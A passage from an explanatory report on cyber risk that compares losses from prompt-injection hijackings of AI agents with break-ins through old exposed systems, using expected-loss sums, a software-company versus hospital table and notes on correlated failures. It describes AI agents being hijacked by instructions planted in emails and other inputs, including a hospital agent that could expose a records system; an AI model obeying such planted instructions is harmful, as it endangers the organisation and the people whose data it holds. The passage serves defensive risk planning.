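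IBM's study can't show which threat is more common either. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that incidents involving AI models and applications rose from 13% to 21% in a year. Comparing that 21% with the one in four malicious breaches that were AI-enabled doesn't settle the question, because the 21% includes attacks through compromised connections, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, many of which needed no prompt injection, and many of the AI-enabled breaches involved no agent.

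### What the averages hide

With an average of 0.365 hijackings a year, the company's expected loss is $73,000 a year whether its 50 agents fail independently or all together, but the size and frequency of the losses differ. If the agents fail independently, the company has about a 31% chance of at least one hijacking in any year, usually at a cost of $200,000. If they all fail together, it should expect an incident only once in about 137 years, but that incident would cost $10 million. A large company might not care which of these it faces, but the second could bankrupt a small one.

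Real agents probably fall in between. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions in their survey. Many of the 36.5 injections in the example could therefore be near copies of each other, and near copies would tend to succeed or fail together.

Rare, very large losses cause a similar problem for intrusion. Suppose 99 out of 100 break-ins cost $500,000 and the hundredth costs $50.5 million. The average is still $1 million. At 0.4 break-ins a year, the company would suffer the large loss about once in 250 years, but that loss would account for just over half of the expected annual cost. The company's own records would almost certainly not include one, so an estimate based on them would be $200,000 a year instead of $400,000.

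An expected-loss calculation also assumes that attackers won't respond to changes in a company's defenses. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so their behavior should change when either does. If a company takes its old servers offline, for example, attackers may start sending its agents more email. The calculation still helps show which inputs matter most, but a company should redo it whenever its defenses change.

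### How the answer depends on the organization

This example compares a software company that has 500 well-connected agents and very few servers that outsiders can reach with a hospital that has old, exposed systems and no agents. These inputs are also invented. Both organizations face 400 intrusion attempts a year, and the other rates and costs are the same as before except where the table lists new values.

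| | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | None |
| Expected hijackings a year | 3.65 | 0 |
| Loss from hijacking | $730,000 | $0 |
| Success rate of intrusion attempts | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Expected break-ins a year | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Loss from intrusion | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Total expected loss | $770,000 | $800,000 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the two organizations should spend their money differently. Halving the success rate of injections would save the software company $365,000 a year and the hospital nothing. Halving the success rate of intrusions would save the hospital $400,000 and the software company $20,000.

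At the end of 2026, attackers' own agents are probably the larger risk for most organizations. Old, exposed systems are common, the NCSC and the FBI have both reported a rise in attacks on them, and there are still few recorded cases of serious harm from hijacked agents. This judgment is least certain for companies like the software firm, and it could become wrong for many others as they deploy more agents and give them more access.

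The hospital's answer may change over time. *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026* (2026), which Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-IE, wrote for public bodies, warns that adopting AI "fundamentally changes an organisation's risk profile" and that behavior can change as suppliers update their models. Suppose the hospital takes its old records system off the internet, then gives a new agent access to it to answer patients' emails. Outside agents could no longer reach the system directly, but anyone who could email the hospital might be able to reach it through the new agent.
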